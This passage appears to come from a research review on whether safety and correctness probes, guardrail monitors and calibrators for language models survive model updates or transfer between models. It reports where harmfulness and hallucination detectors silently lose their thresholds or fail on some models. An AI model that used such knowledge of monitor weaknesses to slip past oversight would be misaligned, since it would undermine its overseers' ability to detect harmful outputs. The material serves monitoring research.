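Tsatsos's and Duan's results agree more than their headline findings suggest, because XSTest was also the most stable of Duan's four test sets. The results for harmfulness are harder to reconcile. On prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, 36% of Duan's cells had a big drop. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used the same dataset and a similar one in 18 tests covering 16 public model updates, including the step from base model to assistant. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

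Probe design probably explains part of this. Shire and Kim averaged activations over tokens, trained on 3,200 prompts, and chose the layer and regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights) by testing on held-out prompts from the old model. Duan's probes read one token and had at most about 600 training prompts, and the results include probes at all six layers. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, AUROC fell by up to 0.11, or 0.16 with weaker regularisation. When they read only the last position, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048. Averaging over tokens also made probes more robust in ProbeDrift.

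However, a stable test set doesn't guarantee a stable probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also tested XSTest probes and found that small rounds of refusal training made standard probes stale, while quantization alone did not. (Probes that use an input's similarity to fixed reference prompts degraded less.) According to Shire and Kim, the losses after refusal training averaged 5 to 10 points of AUROC across layers.

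### A stable ranking doesn't protect the threshold

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe trained on Mistral-7B v0.1 flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, although its AUROC had only moved from 0.917 to 0.911. On the next release of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe trained on the earlier release caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which depend on AUROC.

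Eight of the ten increases come from the first set of tests, in which the assistants received prompts without their usual chat template. The unusual input may have changed the scores as much as the new weights did. In the second set, which mostly used the proper templates, three of nine thresholds failed. The four later post-training steps in that set, in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter, consistent with the small changes reported in other studies at those stages.

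Most of the change was a shift and a stretch of the scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then used them to predict the false-alarm rate. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90% of 63 tests, and in 77% of the 22 where the rate had clearly changed. If correctness probes behave the same way, an update could leave their rankings mostly intact but make their probabilities wrong. Platt scaling, which also shifts and stretches scores, could then correct much of the error.

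### Realignment without labels

Since the signal mostly survives, an operator may be able to move the new activations back instead of training a new probe. Duan tested this with a method called label-free realignment:

1. Collect prompts without labels, and run each one through both the old and the updated model.
2. Record the two activations at the probe's layer, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$, as a pair.
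3. Fit a matrix $A$ so that $A h_{\text{new}}$ is close to $h_{\text{old}}$ across the pairs.
4. For each new prompt, run the updated model, multiply its activation by $A$, and apply the old probe to the result.

The same matrix works for every probe at a given layer. With a linear probe, it adds no computation at run time, because $w^\top(Ah) = (A^\top w)^\top h$ and the operator can therefore multiply the matrix into the probe's weights once. Realignment in effect produces a new linear probe without new labels.

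Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and it repaired all 111. Frozen personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment raised them to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs made performance much worse, as did random rotations, so the correct pairing matters.

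The test for a successful repair was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, so one that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would have passed at 0.71. The averages show that typical repairs did much better, but passing doesn't mean that all 111 probes were as good as before. Because the method always passed, the experiment also couldn't show when an operator would need labels. An anonymous 2026 submission on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B had a less favorable result. As Shire and Kim describe it, realignment closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but sometimes didn't match the retrained probe or did worse than leaving the old one alone.

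Realignment didn't reliably restore thresholds either. Shire and Kim fitted the matrix by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and by finding the best rotation. They applied both methods to the two sets of public updates and to nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own. The ranking held in every case, as it had without realignment. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with rotation. Ridge regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which would compress the scores, but Shire and Kim predicted the amount of compression incorrectly.

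The first step also requires the old model's activations on the same prompts, so an operator who didn't store them must still be able to run the old model.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with many probes may want to know which to test first. Duan trained standard regression models to predict the change in AUROC from facts available before testing the updated model, including the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the old model, the size of its weights and the distance between the two classes. Duan compared these models with a lookup table of average AUROC losses, such as the average for the same update and layer. The table below gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes when Duan withheld one group from training.

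| Group withheld | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The predictor beat the lookup table by the margin of 0.05 that Duan had set in advance, except when the model was unfamiliar. When only 30% of the cells could be tested, choosing them with the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing them with the lookup table or at random.

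The largest improvement, for an unseen family of updates, is less impressive than it looks because LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families. Their results are almost identical, so withholding one leaves a near-copy in the training data. The weak result on an unfamiliar model matters more to operators, because most will use neither of the two models tested. The predictions also cover only the loss in AUROC, so a probe with a low predicted loss may still need a new threshold.

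### Correctness changes with the model

An update can make a model start or stop answering a question correctly, which changes the correctness labels as well as the activations. The change in labels alone can make a frozen probe's probabilities wrong. Probes for harmful prompts avoid this problem because a prompt's harmfulness doesn't depend on the model that receives it.

Realignment could also preserve outdated scores. If the matrix reproduced the old activations perfectly, a probe that reads only the question would give the same scores as before the update. That is harmless if the probe measures a property of the prompt, but the scores would be wrong wherever the update changed the model's knowledge. A single matrix fitted across many prompts won't reproduce the old activations perfectly, so the size of this error is unknown. For probes that read the answer, the operator would also need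 to run the same answer text through both models, even though the updated model might have written a different answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether the correctness signal itself survives. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) compared the best layer's hallucination probe before and after LoRA-style fine-tuning and found gains in some settings and losses in others. Detectors that need no training, such as agreement between samples, improved in almost every setting. The near-complete recovery that Duan found for safety properties may therefore not hold for correctness.

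*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, an anonymous 2026 submission summarised by Shire and Kim, provides a more direct test. It studies probes that predict the errors of models that handle images as well as text. Post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores by a common amount, so their ranking survived but their calibration drifted. The submission also shows that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update, because two updates can produce the same scores but different accuracy, and distinguishing them requires labels.

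### A correctness probe reused during reinforcement learning

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test on text models in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, using a method called CoCal. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using a program to mark its answers right or wrong. They also used these answers to train a small neural network, the companion, to predict correctness from the model's last-layer activations. After 120 training steps, the companion had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, averaged over five sets of competition and other mathematics problems. Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.172 and an AUROC of 0.843. Agreement among ten samples had a slightly better AUROC than the companion (0.904) but a higher ECE (0.129).

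Ni and colleagues trained companions on the answers collected up to steps 40, 80 and 120, then tested each on the model at the other two steps. Across the six combinations, ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. Calibration and discrimination were both good, but only three combinations test an older companion on a newer model. In the other three, the companion had already been trained on answers from the stage it was tested on.

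The updates were also probably mild. Reinforcement learning moved activations very little in the models Tsatsos checked. From step 40 to step 120, accuracy stayed between 86% and 89% on MATH500, though it rose from 39% to 47% on the 2024 AIME problems. A supervised fine-tune that changed both activations and accuracy more would be a harder test.

The researchers also tested the companion on versions of Qwen3-8B trained by two other methods, DCPO and RLCR, which both teach the model to state its confidence. The companion improved ECE and AUROC at all three stages of DCPO and at step 40 of RLCR, but its results were less consistent at the later RLCR stages. Ni and colleagues suggest that RLCR changes the activations more because the model learns to reason about its own uncertainty. If the baseline is the confidence the models state themselves, a better baseline could also explain the weaker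 consistency. The ECE of RLCR's stated confidence fell from 0.315 at step 40 to 0.097 at step 80, which left the companion much less to improve. Comparing the companion with one retrained on RLCR's own answers would show how much the change of model had reduced its performance.

Training a probe on answers from several versions of the model may make it more robust. Ni and colleagues trained an otherwise similar network only on answers from the final version. On mathematics, it did slightly worse than the network trained on several versions, with an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. The gap was wider on factual questions, which neither network had trained on, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.726. However, the answers from earlier versions also included more mistakes, which could explain part of the multi-version network's advantage.

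## Can a probe be carried over to a different model?

A fine-tuned model inherits its activation coordinates from the original model, which helps old probes keep working after an update. Separately trained models lack this shared origin, so a probe copied from one to the other usually performs at chance. To transfer a probe between them, a developer can describe each question by how close its activations are to those of shared reference questions, or train a map or a detector to find what the models' activations have in common. Both methods can preserve much of a probe's ranking ability, but they fail on some models without warning, and there is little evidence on whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

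### Why copying fails

Some probes won't run on the new model because its activations differ in length. Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Models also differ in their number of layers, so layer 20 in one model has no obvious counterpart in another.

Matching activation sizes isn't enough to carry a probe over to another model, because training doesn't tie a property to a particular direction. In principle, someone could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its weights so that it gives the same answers, but a probe trained before the rotation would no longer match the property's direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the right direction in one model gives almost no information about the right direction in another.

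Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, copied probes performed close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5), averaging 0.480 on multiple-choice trivia and 0.497 on detecting unsafe answers. The trivia results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, which is consistent with an arbitrary direction that sometimes separates the classes by luck, and sometimes with the classes reversed. Copied probes averaged 0.639 when the model judged the safety of its own answer, but those results also varied widely.

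*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with three published probe methods on Llama, Qwen and Ministral models of equal width. Every method performed well on the model it was trained on and close to chance on the other two. In larger tests, four ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.50 to 0.52 on an unfamiliar model family, but 0.64 to 0.68 on an unfamiliar benchmark with the model unchanged. The training data differed between these tests, but ordinary probes seem to transfer less well to a new model than to new questions.

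### Shared reference examples

Relative representations avoid the mismatch by discarding the coordinates. Bakker and Louizos choose $k$ examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new example by its angles to the anchors. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be a model's activation for example $x$ at layer $\ell$. Joining all $L$ layers gives one long vector $g(x) = [h_0(x), \dots, h_{L-1}(x)]$, and the description is

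$$R(x) = [\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k], \qquad \theta_i = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $g(x)$ has 131,072 numbers, which are reduced to 300 angles, one for each of 300 anchors. A model of any other size also gives 300 angles in the same order, so a probe trained on one model's angles will run on another's. Because the layers are joined, we also don't have to decide which layers in one model correspond to which in the other.

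This invented example uses three anchors and two tiny models. In model A, each activation has two numbers, and the anchors are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). In model B, each activation has three numbers, and the anchors are at (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1). A probe trained on model A computes $\sigma(\theta_1 - 2\theta_2 + \theta_3 - 1)$, with the angles in radians.

| Model | Activation for a new question | Angles to the anchors | Probability |
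|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.87) | 60°, 30°, 120° | 0.75 |
| B, same arrangement as A | (0.87, 0, 0.50) | 60°, 30°, 120° | 0.75 |
| B, slightly different arrangement | (0.77, 0, 0.64) | 50°, 40°, 130° | 0.68 |

If model B arranges the questions exactly as model A does, the probe gives the same probability despite the different coordinates. In real models the arrangements match only roughly, as in the last row, so the scores change.

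The new model needs a single pass over the anchors, without labels. With several source models, the developer can also test each one's probe on the others' labelled data and choose the best. Bakker and Louizos call this "calibrated" transfer, although it selects a probe without calibrating its probabilities. The table shows AUROC averaged over target models, none of which was used to train or select the probes it received. The trivia rows use two-option questions.

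| What the probe predicts | Anchored probe trained on the target | Average transferred probe | Selected transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
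| Correct solution, MATH | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

To compare tasks, Bakker and Louizos subtract 0.5 from each probe's AUROC, then divide the selected probe's result by the target-trained probe's. For MATH, this gives (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. The average is 85% for unsafe answers, 91% for the correct option in trivia, and 99% for predicting which option the model will choose.

Only the MATH result tests an uncertainty estimator in the usual sense. Its probe averages the activations over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the finished solution will be right. The selected probe had never used labels from the target model, yet it matched the 0.779 score of an ordinary single-layer probe trained on that model.

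The trivia probes predict which option is correct, so they don't directly measure whether the model's answer is right. A probe could do this well just by detecting the option the model is about to choose, as long as the model usually chooses correctly. The models answered 96% of the SciQ questions correctly, 87% of the MMLU questions and 69% of the TruthfulQA questions. Transfer also worked best on SciQ, followed by MMLU and then TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, a probe trained on the target model evidently detects more than the model's choice, but little of that extra information seems to transfer.

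A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. The task was again to predict the correct option on MMLU, and the small model's probe scored only 0.682 on its own model. The same explanation could account for this improvement, because a probe that detects the model's choice would score higher on a model that chooses correctly more often. Such a probe would also mark the large model's wrong choices as correct, so the result is weak evidence that developers can build correctness probes on small models and use them on large ones.

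Anchored probes also transferred when both the model and the questions changed. On GSM8K, an ordinary probe trained on the same model's MATH solutions had an AUROC of 0.630. An anchored probe scored 0.753 on the model it was trained on and 0.705 on a different model. The anchors may therefore help probes transfer to new questions as well as new models, at least within mathematics.

### Where anchored probes fail

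Transfer fails most clearly for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on MATH. Probes selected from the other models had an AUROC of 0.524, while an anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. With half as much training data, the figures were 0.531 and 0.785. GPT-OSS's activations therefore contain the information, but it can't be extracted with the rule learned from the other models.

GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in the MATH test, meaning that each token passes through only some of the network. Bakker and Louizos suggest this architecture as one possible cause of the poor transfer, but it did not prevent transfer for the trivia probes, which averaged 0.944 on the same model. GPT-OSS was also set to reason before answering, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the start of an ordinary solution.

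Probes tend to transfer poorly to models that do badly on the task. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Probes from all five other models were near chance on it, with an average AUROC of 0.464, although its own probe worked well. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia set, the target model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the AUROC of probes transferred to it. Transfer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama to the 1-billion-parameter one also failed, with an AUROC of 0.505. We would expect both results if the transferred probes mainly detect which answer the model chose. Bakker and Louizos propose instead that probes from large models may use distinctions that small models lack or represent differently.

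Transferring a probe to a different model hurts its performance more at a strict threshold than in AUROC. When the threshold lets through 10% of incorrect MATH solutions, a probe trained on the target model accepts 49% of correct solutions, while a transferred probe accepts 39%. On BeaverTails prompts, with a 10% false-alarm rate, the share of unsafe answers caught drops from 82% to 64% when the probe is transferred.

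Safety probes transferred unevenly to model families outside the original group. On Toxic-chat, the selected probe scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B but only 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B, where a probe trained on Gemma itself scored 0.869. On BeaverTails, transferred probes scored 0.575 on GPT-OSS and 0.630 on Gemma, while probes trained on those models scored about 0.85. These estimates are imprecise because fewer than 5% of the answers were unsafe, but the gaps are large.

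An operator can't predict these failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos tested whether safety probes transfer better between models that arrange the anchors similarly. The rank correlation between this similarity and AUROC was only 0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. The target model's accuracy is a much better predictor of how well probes transfer on trivia, but measuring it requires labelled answers.

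### The anchors after an update

Anchors also help when a probe's own model changes. Bakker and Louizos tested this with XSTest probes by giving two Qwen2.5 models refusal training, using LoRA or QLoRA and 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of AUROC losses across these four kinds of update.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers joined |
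|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

Joining the layers seems to matter at least as much as using anchors, since the single-layer anchored probe did worse than the ordinary one on the 7-billion-parameter model. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers would separate the two effects. The operator doesn't need to run the anchors through the updated model. Measuring angles to the old anchor activations generally worked as well as recomputing them, or better. On the smaller model, recomputing them after 512 training examples increased the loss from about 0.035 to about 0.06. These results are for safety probes, so a correctness probe could do worse.

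### Maps between two models

Instead of discarding the coordinates, a developer can learn to translate them, much as label-free realignment does between two versions of one model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, run the same text through a small and a large model from one family and fit an affine map at a chosen pair of layers:

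$$h_{\text{small}} \approx h_{\text{large}}P + b$$

They fit a second map in the opposite direction at the same time and add a penalty if the two maps don't roughly undo each other. To reuse a probe from the small model, they map the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and apply the probe there.

On eight two-way text classification datasets, a probe moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. The map used to translate activations between the models introduced substantial errors. When Pythia-70M continued from the translated activations, its next-word prediction loss was 17% higher than normal. A probe can still work despite such errors because it needs the map to preserve only one direction in the activations. However, this was an easy test of transfer, since both models learned from the same data and the probes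 classified text rather than judging whether a model's answer was right.

The layer pairing is harder to choose when models come from different families. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let their method, MATCHA, learn it. For each layer $\ell$ of the model that has the probe, MATCHA first mixes the new model's layers:

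$$\tilde h_\ell = \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j}\, h_j^{\text{new}}, \qquad \alpha_{\ell j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{\ell j} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha_{\ell j}$ depend on the prompt. A projection and a small neural network, shared by all layers, then convert the mixture into the other model's coordinates. Training uses about 1,000 unlabelled conversations that both models have processed. The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each layer draws on several neighbouring layers of the other model. Restricting each layer to a single layer of the other model made the reconstruction clearly worse.

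Sudakov and colleagues tested hallucination probes on TriviaQA across 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With flexible pairing of layers between models, average AUROC was 0.683 when the models were similar in size, 0.658 when the new model was larger than the original, and 0.693 when it was smaller. Pairing layers at the same relative depth gave 0.646 to 0.664, so flexible pairing added at most 0.04. As a rough comparison, the TriviaQA direction in *No Answer Needed* averaged 0.78 on the models it was fitted to, though those models were mostly larger.

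MATCHA reconstructed activations much better than its probe results suggest. In about 96% of cases, the translated activation was the nearest match to the real activation for the same prompt. Telling 300 varied prompts apart is evidently easier than preserving the signal that predicts whether an answer will be right.

Even with a perfect map, as with perfect realignment, a probe that reads only the question would predict which questions its original model answers correctly, not which ones the new model does. The probe would still rank the new model's answers better than chance, because models tend to get the same questions wrong, but it would be wrong about questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. Anchored probes avoid this particular problem because their training never forces one model's activations to match another's.

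### Detectors trained on several models

ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector from 2025, learns a shared space for many models. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, each language model has its own linear adapter, which feeds a common network trained on labelled activations from several models and datasets. A new model needs a new adapter, presumably trained on labelled answers. *ActMap* (2026) kept ACT-ViT's adapter frozen when the task or the model changed, and performance was near chance. The paper didn't test a retrained adapter, so the result shows only that the common network doesn't work without one.

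CHORD is designed to need nothing from the new model in advance. It looks for relations within one answer's activations instead of relying on individual coordinates:

1. Spread each activation over a common width, with zeros in the gaps, and cut it into blocks.
2. Treat each block, at each selected layer and token, as a node in a graph.
3. Describe every pair of nodes by how far apart they are in layer, token and block, and by how similar their contents are.
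4. Combine the nodes with an attention network that takes these relations into account, and output a probability that the answer is truthful.

Deng and colleagues trained CHORD on labelled answers from two model families and tested it on a third. The training procedure treats one source model at a time as unfamiliar and favours updates that also help on that model. Across eight models and seven benchmarks in question answering, mathematics, code and tool use, CHORD had the highest AUROC in all 56 combinations and averaged 0.804. The best untrained baseline, InterrogateLLM, which checks whether a model can reconstruct the question from its answer, averaged 0.715.

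Both the relations and the training procedure seem necessary for that lead. Without the relation-aware attention, average AUROC fell to 0.708, slightly below InterrogateLLM. With ordinary training on the same models, it fell to 0.727. The lead was smallest on programming problems, where AUROC was 0.734 against 0.694.

CHORD's results are the strongest for transfer to an unfamiliar model family, but they have two limits. The new model answered questions from the same benchmarks as the source models, so the tests don't cover a new model and new kinds of question together. The labels also count answers such as "I don't know" as truthful, so a detector can get part of its score by recognising them. Such answers are usually easy to spot, and recognising them doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct.

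### What each method needs

All five methods need access to the new model's activations, unlike detectors that read another model's text. The table lists what else each method needs.

| Method | From the new model | From the source models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | One unlabelled pass over 300 to 600 examples | Labelled examples from one model, or several to select a probe |
| Model stitching | Activations on text that both models process | A trained probe and activations on the same text |
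| MATCHA | Activations on about 1,000 prompts, with a new map for each pair | A trained probe and activations on the same prompts |
| ACT-ViT | Examples to train an adapter, presumably labelled | Labelled answers from several models |
| CHORD | Nothing before use | Labelled answers from several models |

Operators who frequently replace models have a practical reason to prefer anchors to maps. Moving probes in every direction among ten models would take 90 maps, one for each ordered pair, whereas using anchors would take only ten passes over them, one per model.

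### How much structure do the models share?

Separately trained models arrange examples in partly similar ways. Bakker and Louizos tested this by giving a matching program only the distances between 600 anchors in each of two models and having it match each anchor in one model to the same anchor in the other. It matched 20.7% correctly, against 0.16% by chance. Safety probes transferred with the program's pairing averaged 0.790, compared with 0.832 with the true pairing and 0.548 with random ones. The similarity was weaker between model families, where the program matched only 5% to 10% of the anchors correctly.

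Even if two models arrange examples similarly, a probe isn't guaranteed to transfer between them. Deng and colleagues compared each example's ten nearest neighbours in two models. With simple graphs of relations between tokens, the models shared 17% to 30% of neighbours, and detectors trained on one model had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on the other. With graphs that also included layers and blocks, the overlap was slightly lower, at 15% to 30%, but the AUROC was higher, at 0.69 to 0.73.

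Successful transfer does not prove that models represent their own correctness in the same way. If two models fail on the same hard problems, a probe that detects hard problems will work on both. A stricter test would use only problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. On those problems, a probe that had only learned difficulty would predict the source model's results correctly and the target's backwards. Transfer can also fail when the target model has a signal of correctness. GPT-OSS clearly has one, but not in the place the shared rule reads.

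### A transferred ranking still lacks a scale

These studies mostly report AUROC, which does not measure calibration, and models differ enough in accuracy to make a transferred probe miscalibrated. Among the MATH solutions long enough for the anchored probes to be applied, Qwen3-4B got 85% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 43% right, which gives odds of a right solution of 5.7 to 1 for Qwen and 0.77 to 1 for Llama. If a probe were perfectly calibrated on Qwen, and its scores for right and wrong solutions had the same distributions on Llama, the odds at every score would be lower on Llama by a factor of about 7.4. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, would then correspond to odds of 1.2 to 1 on Llama, a probability of about 0.55.

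A probe's scores can also shift when it is carried over to a different model. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear safety probe with a small neural network, its scores on other models clustered at the extremes, and AUROC averaged 0.577 on BeaverTails. The network was standardising the new model's angles with the source model's means and spreads. Taking the means and spreads from the new model's own anchors instead raised AUROC to 0.765 and required no labels. The same correction barely changed the AUROC of linear probes, but a shift common to all their scores would not affect AUROC.

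*HALMES* (2026) moved hallucination detectors between a Qwen and an InternVL model, both of which handle images as well as text. AUROC fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other, so the detectors still ranked passages usefully. But they flagged about 34% of normal passages in both directions, which could leave an operator with many false alarms. The detector moved from Qwen to InternVL also caught 93% of the passages prone to hallucination, so it was mainly too sensitive. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but choosing one requires labelled answers from the new model.

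## Can one estimator judge the answers of many models?

Unlike probes, external calibrators need only text, so they work on models available only through an API. Current calibrators rank answers from unfamiliar models nearly as well as answers from the models they were trained on. However, their headline scores overstate how well they judge individual answers, because much of the ranking can come from telling hard benchmarks from easy ones.

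In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues trained probes and LoRA adapters on a model's hidden states to predict whether its answers were right, which requires open weights. APRICOT (Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate model on the questions given to one model and its answers, so it also worked for models available only through an API. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to many answering models at once.

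### Does a model know something an outsider can't read?

If a model has private information about its own correctness, a calibrator given only text should do worse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, A's classifier gave an average probability of 0.46 and B's gave 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's gave 0.41 and B's gave 0.48. Each classifier therefore had some information specific to its own model, but not much.

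In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is mostly a skill that models share and can learn from a record of past answers. They fine-tuned pairs of models to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When both could read Llama-3-70B's answer, Qwen2.5-72B predicted its correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.79. But Qwen is stronger and can answer more of the questions correctly, so this comparison can't separate self-knowledge from general ability.

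Averaging over both models in a pair largely removes this problem, because a better judge raises both the average for its own answers and the average for the other model's. The first row of the table uses the two models from 2022, and the other rows use the results of Xiao and colleagues.

| Pair of models | Predictor reads | AUROC on own answers | AUROC on the other's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
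| Two 12B models | Question | 0.868 | 0.855 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

When the predictor reads only the question, a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does, by about 0.01. When the predictor also reads the answer, the other model does slightly better. A likely reason is that a model tends to accept its own mistakes, while another model may know the right answer. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but the pattern suggests that the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do. External calibrators read the answer,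 so they work in the setting where the pattern favours a different model from the one that answered.

The best evidence for private knowledge comes from *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. On full test sets of factual questions, the model's own probe and the best outside probe differed by at most about 0.02 in AUROC. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so an outside probe could do well by predicting the success of the model whose activations it used. The researchers therefore also tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

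There, the model's own activations gave better predictions on all three factual datasets. When the outside models included one with 32 billion parameters, the lead averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers for the three smaller models, and most of these differences were statistically significant. A model's own activations had no such advantage on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that recall depends on what a particular model has stored, while any model's activations can reflect how difficult a mathematics problem is.

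This lead doesn't show that an operator would gain much from a model's own activations. The outside probe is at a disadvantage on these questions because anything it has learned about its own model's success leads it to wrong predictions. The published differences imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, so they were close to chance too. These probes read only the question, and a calibrator that also reads the answer might do better.

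Models can have information that their text doesn't reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. A probe on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.990 on the same trials, so an estimator doesn't need the first model's activations if it can use another model that understands the problem. For ordinary generated answers, Villuri and colleagues found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states.

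Results are also mixed on whether models can predict their own behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behavior helped predict that behavior better than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how they would respond to changed prompts, and each predicted the other's responses as accurately as its own. Neither result is directly about whether answers are correct.

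### Pooling the records of several models

Xiao and colleagues used their finding to build one calibrator for many models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on MMLU answers from eight models, roughly 10,000 from each. The calibrator reads the answering model's name, the question and the full response, and its probability of replying "yes" is the score. For comparison, they trained specialist calibrators, also based on Qwen3-8B, each on the answers of a single model. The table gives AUROC on new questions.

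| Answering model | Specialist calibrator | Pooled calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (in the pool) | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-3-27B (in the pool) | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the pool) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not in the pool) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The pooled calibrator matched or beat the specialists even on models that were not in its training data. It was trained on eight times as many answers as each specialist, so some of its lead may come from the amount of data. Either way, an operator with a new model benefits because the pooled calibrator works before anyone has labelled that model's answers.

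Giving the calibrator the letter of the chosen option as well as the question raised the pooled calibrator's accuracy by 7 points and the specialist's by 4. Judging whether an option is true requires knowledge of the subject, which helps with any model's answers. The answering model's name mattered much less. Removing it lowered the AUROC of the version given the letter only from 0.852 to 0.847.

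The pooled calibrator's ranking also transferred to new questions better than its probabilities did. On TriviaQA, the calibrator trained on MMLU had nearly the same AUROC as a specialist trained on TriviaQA (0.896 vs. 0.895), but its ECE was much higher (0.105 vs. 0.023).

### Pinocchio on unfamiliar models

Hayes and colleagues tested the same approach on newer models and harder questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text, to make a calibrator called Pinocchio. They trained it on 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, to 20 benchmarks in mathematics, science, professional work and image understanding. Pinocchio's prompt contains the benchmark's name, the answering model's name, the question and up to 800 characters of the answer. In a single pass, it estimates the probability that the answer is right.

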